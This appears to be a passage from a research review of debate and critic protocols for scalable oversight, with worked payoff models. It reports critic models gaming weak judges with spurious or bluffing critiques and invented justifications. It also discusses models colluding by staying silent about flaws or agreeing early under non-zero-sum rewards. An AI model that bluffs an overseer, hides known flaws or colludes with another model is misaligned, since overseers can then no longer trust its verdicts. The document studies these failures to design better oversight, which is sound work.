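The June post added mathematics problems, and debate now beat consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. In one of the new successes, gpt-oss on mathematics, debate still did no better than having the judge read the solution alone. Macro-F1 was 0.746 after debate, 0.682 after consultancy, and 0.750 when the judge read only the solution. The proposer's extra arguments misled the judge, and the critic only offset their effect.

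A commenter worried that macro-F1 gives higher scores to any judge that accepts and rejects in more equal numbers, even if its verdicts are random. In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated that, for the larger Qwen models on programming, random verdicts with the same acceptance rates would have produced a difference of about one point, compared with the 14 they had measured. Plain accuracy also rose in all five successful combinations, by 2.5 to 10.9 points.

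The same commenter said that a critic with no duty to oppose sounded like "a scaffolded grader" and left the adversarial case untested. The researchers agreed that their version is not adversarial. They described a possible training reward in which, when the two sides disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, neither gains or loses, unless the shared answer is wrong, in which case both lose. This would discourage careless agreement, but applying the penalty requires knowing that the shared answer is wrong.

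### Working together: Disagreement Resolution

Some researchers want to remove the competition between debaters entirely. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) describes three bad habits in competitive debates: misrepresenting what the task requires, sounding overconfident, and repeating the other side's argument almost word for word instead of checking it. It proposes that both debaters instead aim to give the judge new information about the right answer. Debaters would be rewarded for correcting their opponent or admitting their own errors, but not for repetition. However, this reward is hard to calculate when nobody knows the right answer.

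Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, borrowed from human mediation, where a mediator helps two people reach agreement instead of choosing a winner. Their protocol has five steps:

1. Two models answer a question separately and explain their reasoning. The protocol continues if they disagree.
2. Each model reads the other's reasoning, lists the points of conflict and says who has the stronger argument on each. The aim is to find the *crux*, the disputed premise or step behind the disagreement.
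3. Each model updates its confidence, then keeps its answer or adopts the other's.
4. They stop when they agree, or after five turns.
5. The judge reads their final positions and gives a verdict. It may reject an answer that both models accept.

In one of the paper's examples, the models have to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each once, and identify an intermediate result. The right one is 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. In the ordinary debate, GPT-4o had to defend 6. It never found a calculation that led from 6 to 24, and by the fourth round it admitted that the other solution was valid. But it kept defending 6 because the rules did not let it switch. Disagreement Resolution would let it switch to 3/7 at that point.

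The main experiment paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking. It used 620 expert-level questions on which the two models in a pair disagreed and exactly one was right. Two much weaker models served as judges.

| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after two separate consultancies | 57.0% |
| Judge after Disagreement Resolution | 62.1% |
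| The stronger model in each pair, with no judge | 64.6% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 combinations of models, judges and question sets.

### How much did cooperation contribute?

Cooperation's 12.9-point advantage over debate is partly due to how badly debate did. Exactly one of the two answers was right, so a judge could have matched the debate score by guessing at random. Judges did 7.8 points better than in debate when the two models argued separately, without replying to each other. Cooperation was only 5.1 points better than these separate arguments.

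The judge contributed very little. The models reached agreement on about 98% of the questions, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. Jiang and colleagues prove a theorem that explains why the judge's ability then hardly matters. Leaving out rare errors, the judge's accuracy is

P(agree on the right answer) + P(still disagree) × *q*,

where *q* is the chance that the judge picks the right side when the models still disagree. Suppose they agree on the right answer 60% of the time, agree on the wrong one 36% of the time and remain divided 4% of the time. A judge who tosses a coin will be right 62% of the time, and one who always picks the right side will be right 64% of the time. This is convenient if the judge is weak, but it also means that the judge can do little to catch a mistake.

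Trusting the stronger model would have worked slightly better than Disagreement Resolution, but a user may not know which model is stronger. Jiang and colleagues addressed this by selecting questions so that each model was initially right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution still beat debate in 11 of 12 combinations. Its accuracy was between 60% and 77% on two of the three sets of questions. This is the best evidence that the discussion itself helped, because those scores are well above the 50% a user would get by always trusting one model.

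The third set, Humanity's Last Exam, shows what Jiang and colleagues call an *agreement trap*, where both models settle on the wrong answer. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 was initially right on 64% of these questions and GPT-4o on the other 36%. After the two models discussed the questions, the judge was right only about 38% of the time. Since this pair almost always agreed in the end, they must have settled on the wrong answer for about six questions in ten.

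GPT-4o changed its answer in 86% of its recorded moves. It switched to the right answer in 50% of all moves and away from it in 36%. Abandoning a right answer is a form of early concession, but here it looks like open-mindedness. The judge could not detect it from the models' stated confidence, because they tended to be confident whether they were switching to the right answer or away from it.

Another theorem is that Disagreement Resolution is at least as accurate as debate if the judge is weak enough and the models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. The proof shows that the models agree on the right answer with probability at least 1 − 8β, where the calibration error β is the average squared difference between a model's confidence in the right answer and whether it chose that answer (1 if it did, 0 if not).

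This guarantee beats a coin toss only if β is below 1/16, or 0.0625. No model in the experiment achieved this on average for any type of move. The lowest score was 0.068, and moves that ended on the wrong answer scored between 0.41 and 0.55. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the protocol worked with these models.

Disagreement Resolution's advantage over debate also seems to depend on a weak judge. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, it was 6.3 points better for the weakest judges but about three points worse for the stronger ones. Stronger judges can apparently learn something from opposing arguments that they would miss if they saw only an agreed answer.

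The selection of questions also excludes cases where both models start with the same wrong answer. In those cases, the models have no disagreement to resolve and the judge hears no objection, while an assigned opponent would at least have to attack the answer. Nobody can restrict real use to questions where one of the models is right, so the 62.1% does not predict the protocol's general accuracy.

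### Do only opposed rewards prevent collusion?

Jiang and colleagues assume that the models mostly follow instructions and reason honestly. They say a fundamentally dishonest model would threaten debate and Disagreement Resolution to a similar degree. Defenders of debate would disagree, because Irving and colleagues made debate zero-sum so that each side would gain by exposing the other's dishonesty.

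A 2020 forum post, *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, explains how a debater can gain by staying silent when the two sides' rewards are not quite opposed. Suppose Bob sees a flaw in Alice's argument. If he mentions it, there is a 40% chance that he wins and a 60% chance that the judge is confused. If he stays silent, each has a 50% chance of winning. A win is worth 1 point and a loss −1.

| Rule for a confused judge | Bob mentions the flaw | Bob keeps quiet |
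|---|---|---|
| A draw, worth 0 to each | 0.4 | 0 |
| Both lose | −0.2 | 0 |

The second rule gives Bob a reason to hide the flaw, although it looks sensible because it punishes debaters for confusing the judge. The post suggests testing any change to the rules by imagining the debaters as greedy, extremely clever people. It concludes that fully opposed rewards are critical when people use debate to verify that an AI's answers are safe.

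The argument applies even more strongly to cooperation. Suppose developers trained models with Disagreement Resolution and rewarded both models whenever the judge accepted their shared answer. A judge that accepts 605 of 607 agreed answers would reward almost any agreement, so the models could earn the full reward by agreeing immediately. They would not need a secret plan, because training itself would reinforce quick agreement. Jiang and colleagues did not train their models, so their experiment cannot show whether this would happen.

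Supporters of cooperation can reasonably reply that opposed rewards encourage a critic to invent flaws as well as report them, and both groups that trained critics this way saw them attack correct solutions. Opposed rewards also don't rule out collusion, because a single model that plays both sides may withhold the same objection on each. Using two models from different developers, as Jiang and colleagues did, may protect against collusion better than opposing two copies of one model.

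The best counterargument is that an invented flaw is easier to catch than a hidden one. A better judge can check a false objection because it appears in the transcript, but if two models agree to leave a flaw out, the judge has to find it alone.

I find this answer convincing for training, where models have many chances to learn that agreeing is rewarded. The case for cooperation is stronger when people consult finished models that gain nothing from the verdict, especially if the judge is too weak to follow an argument between experts. Even then, people could ask a separate critic to attack the agreed answer, so that the judge still hears an objection. This would catch some agreement traps, though only if the critic doesn't share the models' mistake and the judge is willing to reject an answer that two experts accept.

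## How should training score silence, concession and misleading argument?

Training assigns a score to every move a critic can make, even if nobody chose that score on purpose. Under the constant-sum reward, critics gain nothing by confirming sound work, so they soon stop doing it. Developers can change these scores, but first they need to know how much each failure harms the proposer's training.

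### Comparing the harms

The proposer learns from the gap between how often the judge accepts sound solutions and how often it accepts flawed ones. Suppose that with a working critic the judge accepts 90% of sound solutions and 20% of flawed ones, a gap of 70 points. With no critic, it still accepts 90% of sound solutions but also accepts 60% of flawed ones, so the gap falls to 30 points. The table shows how the gap changes if the critic fails in only one way, either a fifth of the time or always. All the numbers are invented.

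| Critic's failure | A fifth of the time | Always |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses openly, and the developers discard the exchange | 70 points, from fewer exchanges | No exchanges left |
| Keeps quiet about a flaw | 62 points | 30 points |
| Wins with a spurious critique of a sound solution | 52 points | −20 points |

An open refusal leaves a problem without a critique, but developers can count refusals and give the same problems to another critic. The gap is more serious if the refusals cluster, because a critic that refuses every question about computer security leaves the proposer untrained on that subject. Developers also have to log refusals as refusals, because a critic that refuses to assess a solution should not count as having confirmed it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of the programs that check answers in mathematical training, similarly counts crashes separately from rejections,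 so that a program that crashes on a wrong answer gets no credit for rejecting it.

A silent critic lets errors through, but at worst the judge is in the same position as with no critic. Vouching for a flawed solution is worse, because the judge may trust the critic and check less.

A successful spurious critique corrupts the reward, because the proposer loses reward for sound work. If this happens often enough, the proposer would be better off without a critic. In the table's last cell, it earns more for flawed work than for sound work, although a critic that persuasive would probably defeat flawed solutions too, so the real gap would be closer to zero. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes earlier work that treats a checker's mistakes as random noise and corrects the training for them using an estimate of how common they are. This is harder when the critic is still learning, because its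 false objections may succeed more often as training continues.

The order can change outside training. If people use a trained critic to look for bugs in a medical device's software, a missed bug may do far more harm than an hour spent on a false alarm.

### What should a concession earn?

A small model shows how the price of a concession changes a critic's behaviour. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

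A critic reads a solution and thinks it is flawed with probability *q*. It can attack or concede. An attack persuades the judge with probability *h* = 0.8 if the solution is flawed and *f* = 0.3 if it is sound. A successful attack pays 1 and a failed one pays 0, so on average an attack is worth

*qh* + (1 − *q*)*f* = 0.3 + 0.5*q*.

Conceding pays a fixed amount *a*. The critic does best to attack when 0.3 + 0.5*q* is greater than *a*.

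| Pay for conceding | When the critic attacks |
|---|---|
| 0 | Always |
| 0.5 | When *q* is above 0.4 |
| 0.85 | Never |

If conceding earns nothing, the critic attacks even solutions it is certain are sound, because those attacks still win 30% of the time. If conceding earns 0.85, the critic concedes even when it is certain of a flaw, because attacking would earn only 0.8. The critic attacks flawed solutions and concedes on sound ones only if the reward for conceding is between *f* and *h*, which are 0.3 and 0.8 here.

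The right threshold for attacking depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose the judge accepts whatever the critic doesn't attack. Attacking a flawed solution then prevents a wrong acceptance 80% of the time, and attacking a sound one causes a wrong rejection 30% of the time. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the critic should attack when 0.8*q* is greater than 0.3(1 − *q*), or when *q* is above 0.27. A payment of about 0.44 produces that behaviour. If a wrong rejection is twice as bad, the critic should attack only when *q* is above 0.43, and the payment should be about 0.51.

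*f* does not stay at 0.3, because training teaches critics to bluff. If bluffs start to work half the time, an attack is worth 0.5 + 0.3*q*, and a critic that gets 0.5 for conceding will attack everything again. Developers could raise the reward for conceding to 0.6, so that the critic attacks only when *q* is above 0.33, but the gap between *f* and *h* keeps shrinking. Once a bluff works as often as a true objection, no reward for conceding can make critics attack real flaws and concede otherwise. So developers would have to measure *f* throughout training, on problems whose answers they know, and adjust the reward to match.

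The model also assumes that the critic knows its chances. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 policy debates among ten models from early 2025 and asked each debater, after each speech, for a private estimate of its chance of winning. The average estimate was 72.9% after the opening speeches and about 83% at the end, although only one side could win. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides finished at 75% or more. In another set of debates, models faced copies of themselves and were told their chance was exactly 50%, but their estimates still rose to 57.1%.

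If a critic overrates its attacks by ten points, a reward of 0.5 makes it attack when *q* is above 0.2 instead of 0.4. This error matters most for a model that has finished training and learns the rewards from its prompt. A critic still in training is rewarded for actual outcomes, which should correct some of the error. Prompts can help too. When Prasad and Nguyen asked debaters to consider why the opponent might win, the debaters' confidence rose by only about three points over the debate.

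### Fining false objections

Developers can also penalize spurious critiques. Suppose that someone catches half of the critic's attacks on sound work and subtracts 0.4 from its reward each time. The average penalty is 0.2, so the expected reward for attacking a sound solution falls from 0.3 to 0.1. If conceding earns 0.5, the critic attacks only when *q* is above about 0.57.

The penalty alone doesn't change the critic's behavior. If conceding scores 0, attacking a sound solution is still worth 0.1, so the critic attacks everything. Without a reward for conceding, the penalty would have to exceed 0.6 to change that.

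The researchers whose Qwen critic learned to condemn every answer suggested such a penalty, a large one applied whenever the proposer can identify a critique as spurious. But a proposer gains by calling every critique spurious, including the good ones, so somebody has to decide whether it is right. If the same weak judge decides, it will make mistakes in both directions. Suppose it upholds the proposer's complaint against half of the spurious critiques and a fifth of the good ones. The next table shows when the critic attacks if conceding scores 0.5.

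| Fine | Attacks on sound work fined | Attacks on flawed work fined | Critic attacks when *q* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | Half | None | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | Half | A fifth | 0.65 |
| 1 | Half | A fifth | 0.88 |

A large penalty that sometimes falls on honest critics therefore gives them a strong incentive to stay silent. The Qwen researchers said it was unclear whether such patches would lead to a robust protocol or whether subtler failures would keep appearing.

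Developers could avoid the judge's mistakes by penalizing critics only on problems with a known answer, mixed in with the rest. If one problem in ten has a known answer, the penalty must be ten times as large to have the same average effect. The critic must be unable to tell which problems these are, or it will bluff only on the others.

### When the rewards have to add up to 1

If the proposer's and critic's rewards must add up to 1, a critic that earns 0.5 for conceding leaves 0.5 for the proposer. But a proposer with a sound solution earns 0.7 on average when the critic attacks, since the attack fails 70% of the time. The proposer therefore earns less when the critic concedes that the solution is sound than when the critic attacks it.

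Take a critic that can tell sound work from flawed work perfectly.

| Proposer's solution | Critic attacks everything | Critic concedes sound work |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Flawed | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Difference | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The honest critic gives the proposer less incentive to get the answer right than the critic that attacks everything. The proposer may learn to make sound solutions look suspicious, to provoke an attack that will probably fail. Lowering the reward for conceding helps, but the reward has to stay above 0.3 or the critic will go back to attacking, so the difference never gets above 0.5. Concessions might still keep *f* low, because a critic that rarely attacks sound work gets less practice in bluffing.

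If the rewards need not add up to 1, the developers can give the critic 0.5 for conceding and the proposer 1 for solutions the critic concedes. The difference in reward between sound and flawed work rises to 0.8. But the two models then receive 1.5 in total for a concession and only 1 for an attack, whoever wins. Over many exchanges, they can both do better by conceding everything, including flawed work. A single model that plays each role half the time would average 0.75 this way, compared with 0.5 if it always attacked.

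It is less clear whether training would find this arrangement. When a critic lets a flawed solution pass, it gives up 0.3 of its reward so that the proposer can gain 0.8. The Qwen researchers compared each critic's reward only with the rewards of other critics on the same problem, so in their setup a critic would gain nothing in return. A model that planned across both roles could still let flawed solutions pass.

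Silence can earn a higher score even when models haven't planned it. In *PROVE* (2026), which studies collusion between models over long tasks, an agent has to accept or reject a peer's work. If the peer is right with probability *p*, accepting without any evidence earns 10*p* points on average and rejecting earns 10(1 − *p*). For a peer that is right 90% of the time, accepting earns 9 points and rejecting earns 1. Agents learned this from the feedback they received and started accepting work without evidence. Collusion appeared only in later episodes, so a short test would miss it.

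*PROVE* calculates that, in its setting, a penalty for accepting work that turns out to be harmful would have to exceed about 11 to be effective. The required penalty grows without limit as the peer becomes more reliable, because there are fewer bad acceptances to punish. In debate, a critic may therefore become less careful as the proposer improves. *PROVE* instead bases the reward on whether the agent followed the protocol, so that rejecting is always better when the agent has no evidence. A critic trained this way would have to give the judge a reason to accept a solution as well as a reason to reject one. Some sound work would be rejected because nobody could find the evidence in time.

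### Word limits, rebuttals and draws

Kenton and colleagues tried simpler measures in the DeepMind experiments, mainly a limit on critique length of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The prompt included the limit, and the critic lost reward in proportion to how far it went over. The proposer's solution had no length limit.

The word limits kept the critic from overwhelming the judge, and training was similar under all three. Under the 150-word limit, the critic became more aggressive, using more bold type and emphatic language, and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy held steady.

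In the payoff model, a length limit lowers *f* by taking away one way to bluff. It does not test whether an objection is true, and it may also lower *h*. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that it stops the critic from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, even where a longer explanation could help the judge. Judges most need a critic for these errors. Kenton and colleagues call for less restrictive ways to balance the game, or for judges strong enough to make the limits unnecessary.

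Rules about form can also backfire. In a version with no critic, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to write its solution in short numbered steps, so that the judge could check one step at a time. With this rule, the proposer's accuracy peaked lower and later fell faster than without it. They think the formatting took up capacity that the model needed for the mathematics.

Another option is to let the proposer answer the critique. The researchers trained all three turns (solution, critique and rebuttal) together. For each problem, they picked one turn at random, kept the earlier turns fixed and generated several versions of the chosen turn. Each rebuttal was therefore rewarded relative to other rebuttals to the same critique, so a bad original solution could not lower the reward for a good rebuttal.

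Preliminary runs showed no benefit from the rebuttal with the normal judge, but the rebuttal did help with the weakened judge. The weakened judge stayed reliable for longer with a critique than without one, and for longest when there was also a rebuttal. The proposer's accuracy was nearly as high as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

The transcripts are less encouraging, because once the proposer had the last word, it also used bold type and capitals and made accusations against the critic. The judge still paid more attention to the mathematics than it had without a rebuttal. This may be because it could no longer simply believe an unanswered objection, but nobody has tested this explanation.

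Elasky and colleagues found almost no benefit from rebuttals, but their critics weren't trained to win, so rebuttals had fewer bluffs to expose. Kenton and colleagues' normal judge didn't need rebuttals either. A rebuttal seems worth adding when the judge is too weak to check a critique and the critic has learned to exploit that.

Kenton and colleagues also tried allowing draws, which could reward a critic for not attacking sound work. In preliminary runs, this did no better than training without a critic, and possibly worse. The paper mentions these runs only in passing and gives no figures. One possible explanation, from the payoff model, is that a draw worth half a point to each side rewards sound work less than surviving an attack would. Another is that models stop looking for flaws when they can settle for a draw. The result is evidence against draws, but only weak evidence against rewarding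 concessions in general.

### The last word and the unanswered argument

The Qwen critic's back-stab depended on having the final turn. The researchers suggested that both sides write their final statements simultaneously, so that neither speaks last.

This would stop a critic from tailoring its last statement to the proposer's, but it would not stop the back-stab, because the proposer would write its own final statement without knowing about the new objection and so could not answer it. The protocol also needs a rule against new objections in final statements. A sensible exception would be an objection to something the proposer first said in its rebuttal, since the critic could not have raised it earlier. Enforcing the rule is easier than judging the objection, because it only requires comparing the final statement with what came before.

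Prasad and Nguyen's debates had rules of both kinds. In each of the three rounds, the models wrote their speeches without seeing the opponent's speech for that round. The prompts also told debaters that "Dropped arguments are considered conceded" and that the judge would give less weight to late answers to early arguments. A debater also had to quote the exact claim it was answering.

The *dropped-argument rule* penalizes silence without requiring anyone to determine why a debater was silent. A proposer is therefore penalized for ignoring the best objection, even if it answers the weakest one. The rule resembles the closure rule of pragma-dialectics.

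The rule also lets a critic win by raising more objections than the proposer has room to answer. If the critique and the rebuttal may each have 100 words, a critic can raise ten objections in ten words each, which leaves the proposer ten words to answer each one. That is rarely enough, and any objection the proposer skips counts as conceded, even if it was nonsense. A limit on the number of objections would prevent this. The critic in the DeepMind experiments, for example, had instructions to name only the one error that changes the answer.

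A second problem is that the rule treats inability as admission, so an honest debater would lose the point to an obfuscated argument.

A debater's silence should concede only the specific charge it leaves unanswered. If a proposer never answers the charge that it skipped a step, the judge may take it as settled that the step is missing, but not that the final answer is wrong. A judge that treats every missing step as proof of a wrong answer will reject sound solutions for gaps that do not matter.

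Prasad and Nguyen were studying confidence, so they did not compare debates with and without the rule. Their AI judges would not have given a clear answer anyway. Different judges reached different verdicts on the same debate, the same judge could give a different verdict on a second reading, and the side opposing the motion won about 70% of the time. The rule is therefore supported only by argument, and its effect on trained models is unknown.

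### Paying only for objections that survive a check

Fines, limits and rules about turns are all meant to keep the critic from fooling the judge. A different approach is to have an external validator, instead of the judge, check whether the objection is true. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a proposer to write short biographies and a critic to pick out the one fact most likely to be wrong. The validator then checked that fact against Wikipedia. The critic earned 1 and the proposer 0 if the fact was wrong, and the reverse if it was right.

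The rewards still add up to 1, so the critic still gains only when the proposer loses. But the critic gains nothing by bluffing, because emphasis such as capital letters does not change what the validator finds. In the payoff model, *f* drops to about zero, so developers do not need to reward concessions.

When an 8-billion-parameter model wrote eight-sentence biographies, the share of correct facts rose from 65.3% to 88.9%. The score dipped slightly at first because the untrained critic picked trivial or imaginary errors. A rival method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks.

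Most of the critic's accusations were false even at the end, when the validator cleared about 60% of the facts the critic had accused. This did little harm because each false accusation lost, which suggests that a critic does not have to be honest if something reliable checks its claims before they affect the reward. In the DeepMind and Qwen experiments, the judge was the only check.

Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered, using a smaller model.

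| Training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Validator gives random verdicts | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Critic does not learn | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Full method | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Random verdicts left the proposer slightly worse than no training. The proposer got the best score in the last column with a critic that did not learn, but partly by stating fewer facts. A reward for precision alone encourages this withholding. With a critic that kept learning, the proposer got more facts right than before.

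The same thing happened with code, where the critic proposed a test it predicted the program would fail. Over a few rounds, the share of the fixed critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, because the proposer learned what that critic would look for. The trained critic's share stayed above 39%. This supports Kenton and colleagues' conclusion that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer.

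This approach requires a validator, which limits its use. Biographies can be checked against an encyclopedia and programs can be run, but debate is for questions where no such check exists for the whole answer. A particular objection may still be checkable, and *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) builds on this. It requires each critique to include a *witness*, something that lets a verifier with a limited budget test the claim, and counts the critique as valid only if the verifier upholds it. For an incorrect answer, the witness might be a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction. In the counting problem, the number 10 would be enough.

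The requirement also deals with quibbles. A critic that calls the question ambiguous must show that the ambiguity changes the answer, for instance by giving two incompatible readings. The DeepMind critic's complaint that a problem did not say whether its numbers were real or complex would fail unless the two readings led to different answers. Quotations are even easier to check. The protocol in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* compares each quotation with its source word for word, which would have caught the invented quotations that fooled the weakened judge.

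Some true objections cannot be proved briefly. A reviewer may rightly doubt that a study's participants resemble the general population without being able to prove it in a paragraph. If training rewards only objections that come with a short proof, critics will stop raising such doubts, and the proposer will learn that it can safely make errors that are hard to demonstrate.

### Paying the critic for being right

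Developers who have an answer key for some problems can reward the critic for its own accuracy. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) shows why rewarding correct verdicts is not enough. Its critic, a verifier, read mathematical proofs and was rewarded for giving each one the same score as a human expert. On a flawed proof, it could earn the full reward by giving the correct low score and inventing the reasons for it. The developers therefore trained a second model to check whether the errors the verifier named were real and justified the score.

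*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares a verifier's objections with errors that experts have marked, and counts both the errors the verifier missed and the ones it made up. It sensibly does not count further objections as false after the first fatal error in a proof, because nothing after that point has a clear right answer.

Critics can also be trained on whether their advice works. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed model that answered a question, read a critique and revised its answer. The critic's reward depended on an answer key rather than a judge. The researchers first rewarded the critic if the revised answer was correct. This made it too cautious, so its critiques rarely spoiled right answers but left many wrong ones unchanged. They then gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. This made the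 critic too aggressive, and its critiques led the other model to abandon more correct answers.

In both cases the critic had become better at recognising one kind of answer and worse at recognising the other. Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages:

1. The critic earns 1 if it correctly judges whether the original answer is right, and 0 if not.
2. The critic earns 1 if the revised answer is right, plus 0.2 if its own judgement of the original was correct. A further penalty keeps it from drifting far from the critic that the first stage produced.

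The first stage rewards a concession only when there is no flaw. If the critic assigns probability *q* to a flaw, its expected reward is *q* for attacking and 1 − *q* for conceding. It should therefore attack when it considers a flaw more likely than not, and bluffing cannot change that.

On the MATH problems, a 3-billion-parameter model answered 36.9% correctly by itself, 48.6% after revising with the two-stage critic, and 46.1% after revising with the best critic trained only on the revised answers. The critics differed much more in how well they judged the original answers. The two-stage critic was right 82.8% of the time and the other critic 69.3%. When the second stage didn't reward correct judgement, the two-stage critic's accuracy fell to 77.7%, so it seems to lose some of what it learned in the first stage unless training keeps rewarding it.

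*ReCrit* (2026) also scores what happens to an answer after criticism, and sets a different price for each outcome.

| Before criticism | After criticism | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Large |
| Right | Right | Small |
| Wrong | Wrong | Small penalty |
| Right | Wrong | Large penalty |

The largest penalty is for giving up a correct answer, the early concession that lost GPT-4o so many points in the cooperative protocol. Keeping a wrong answer gets a small penalty, because the model may not know better, and a heavy penalty would teach it to change its answers blindly.

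All these methods require known correct answers, which developers won't have for the questions that debate is meant to settle. They could train a critic on problems with an answer key and then use it on harder ones. But the reward for votes overrode the DeepMind critic's "honest broker" prompt, and an accurate critic would probably become less accurate too if later training rewarded only votes. Following Xi and colleagues' second stage, developers could keep rewarding accuracy on the problems with a key while the debates continue on the rest. Nobody seems to have tried this with an adversarial critic and a weaker judge.
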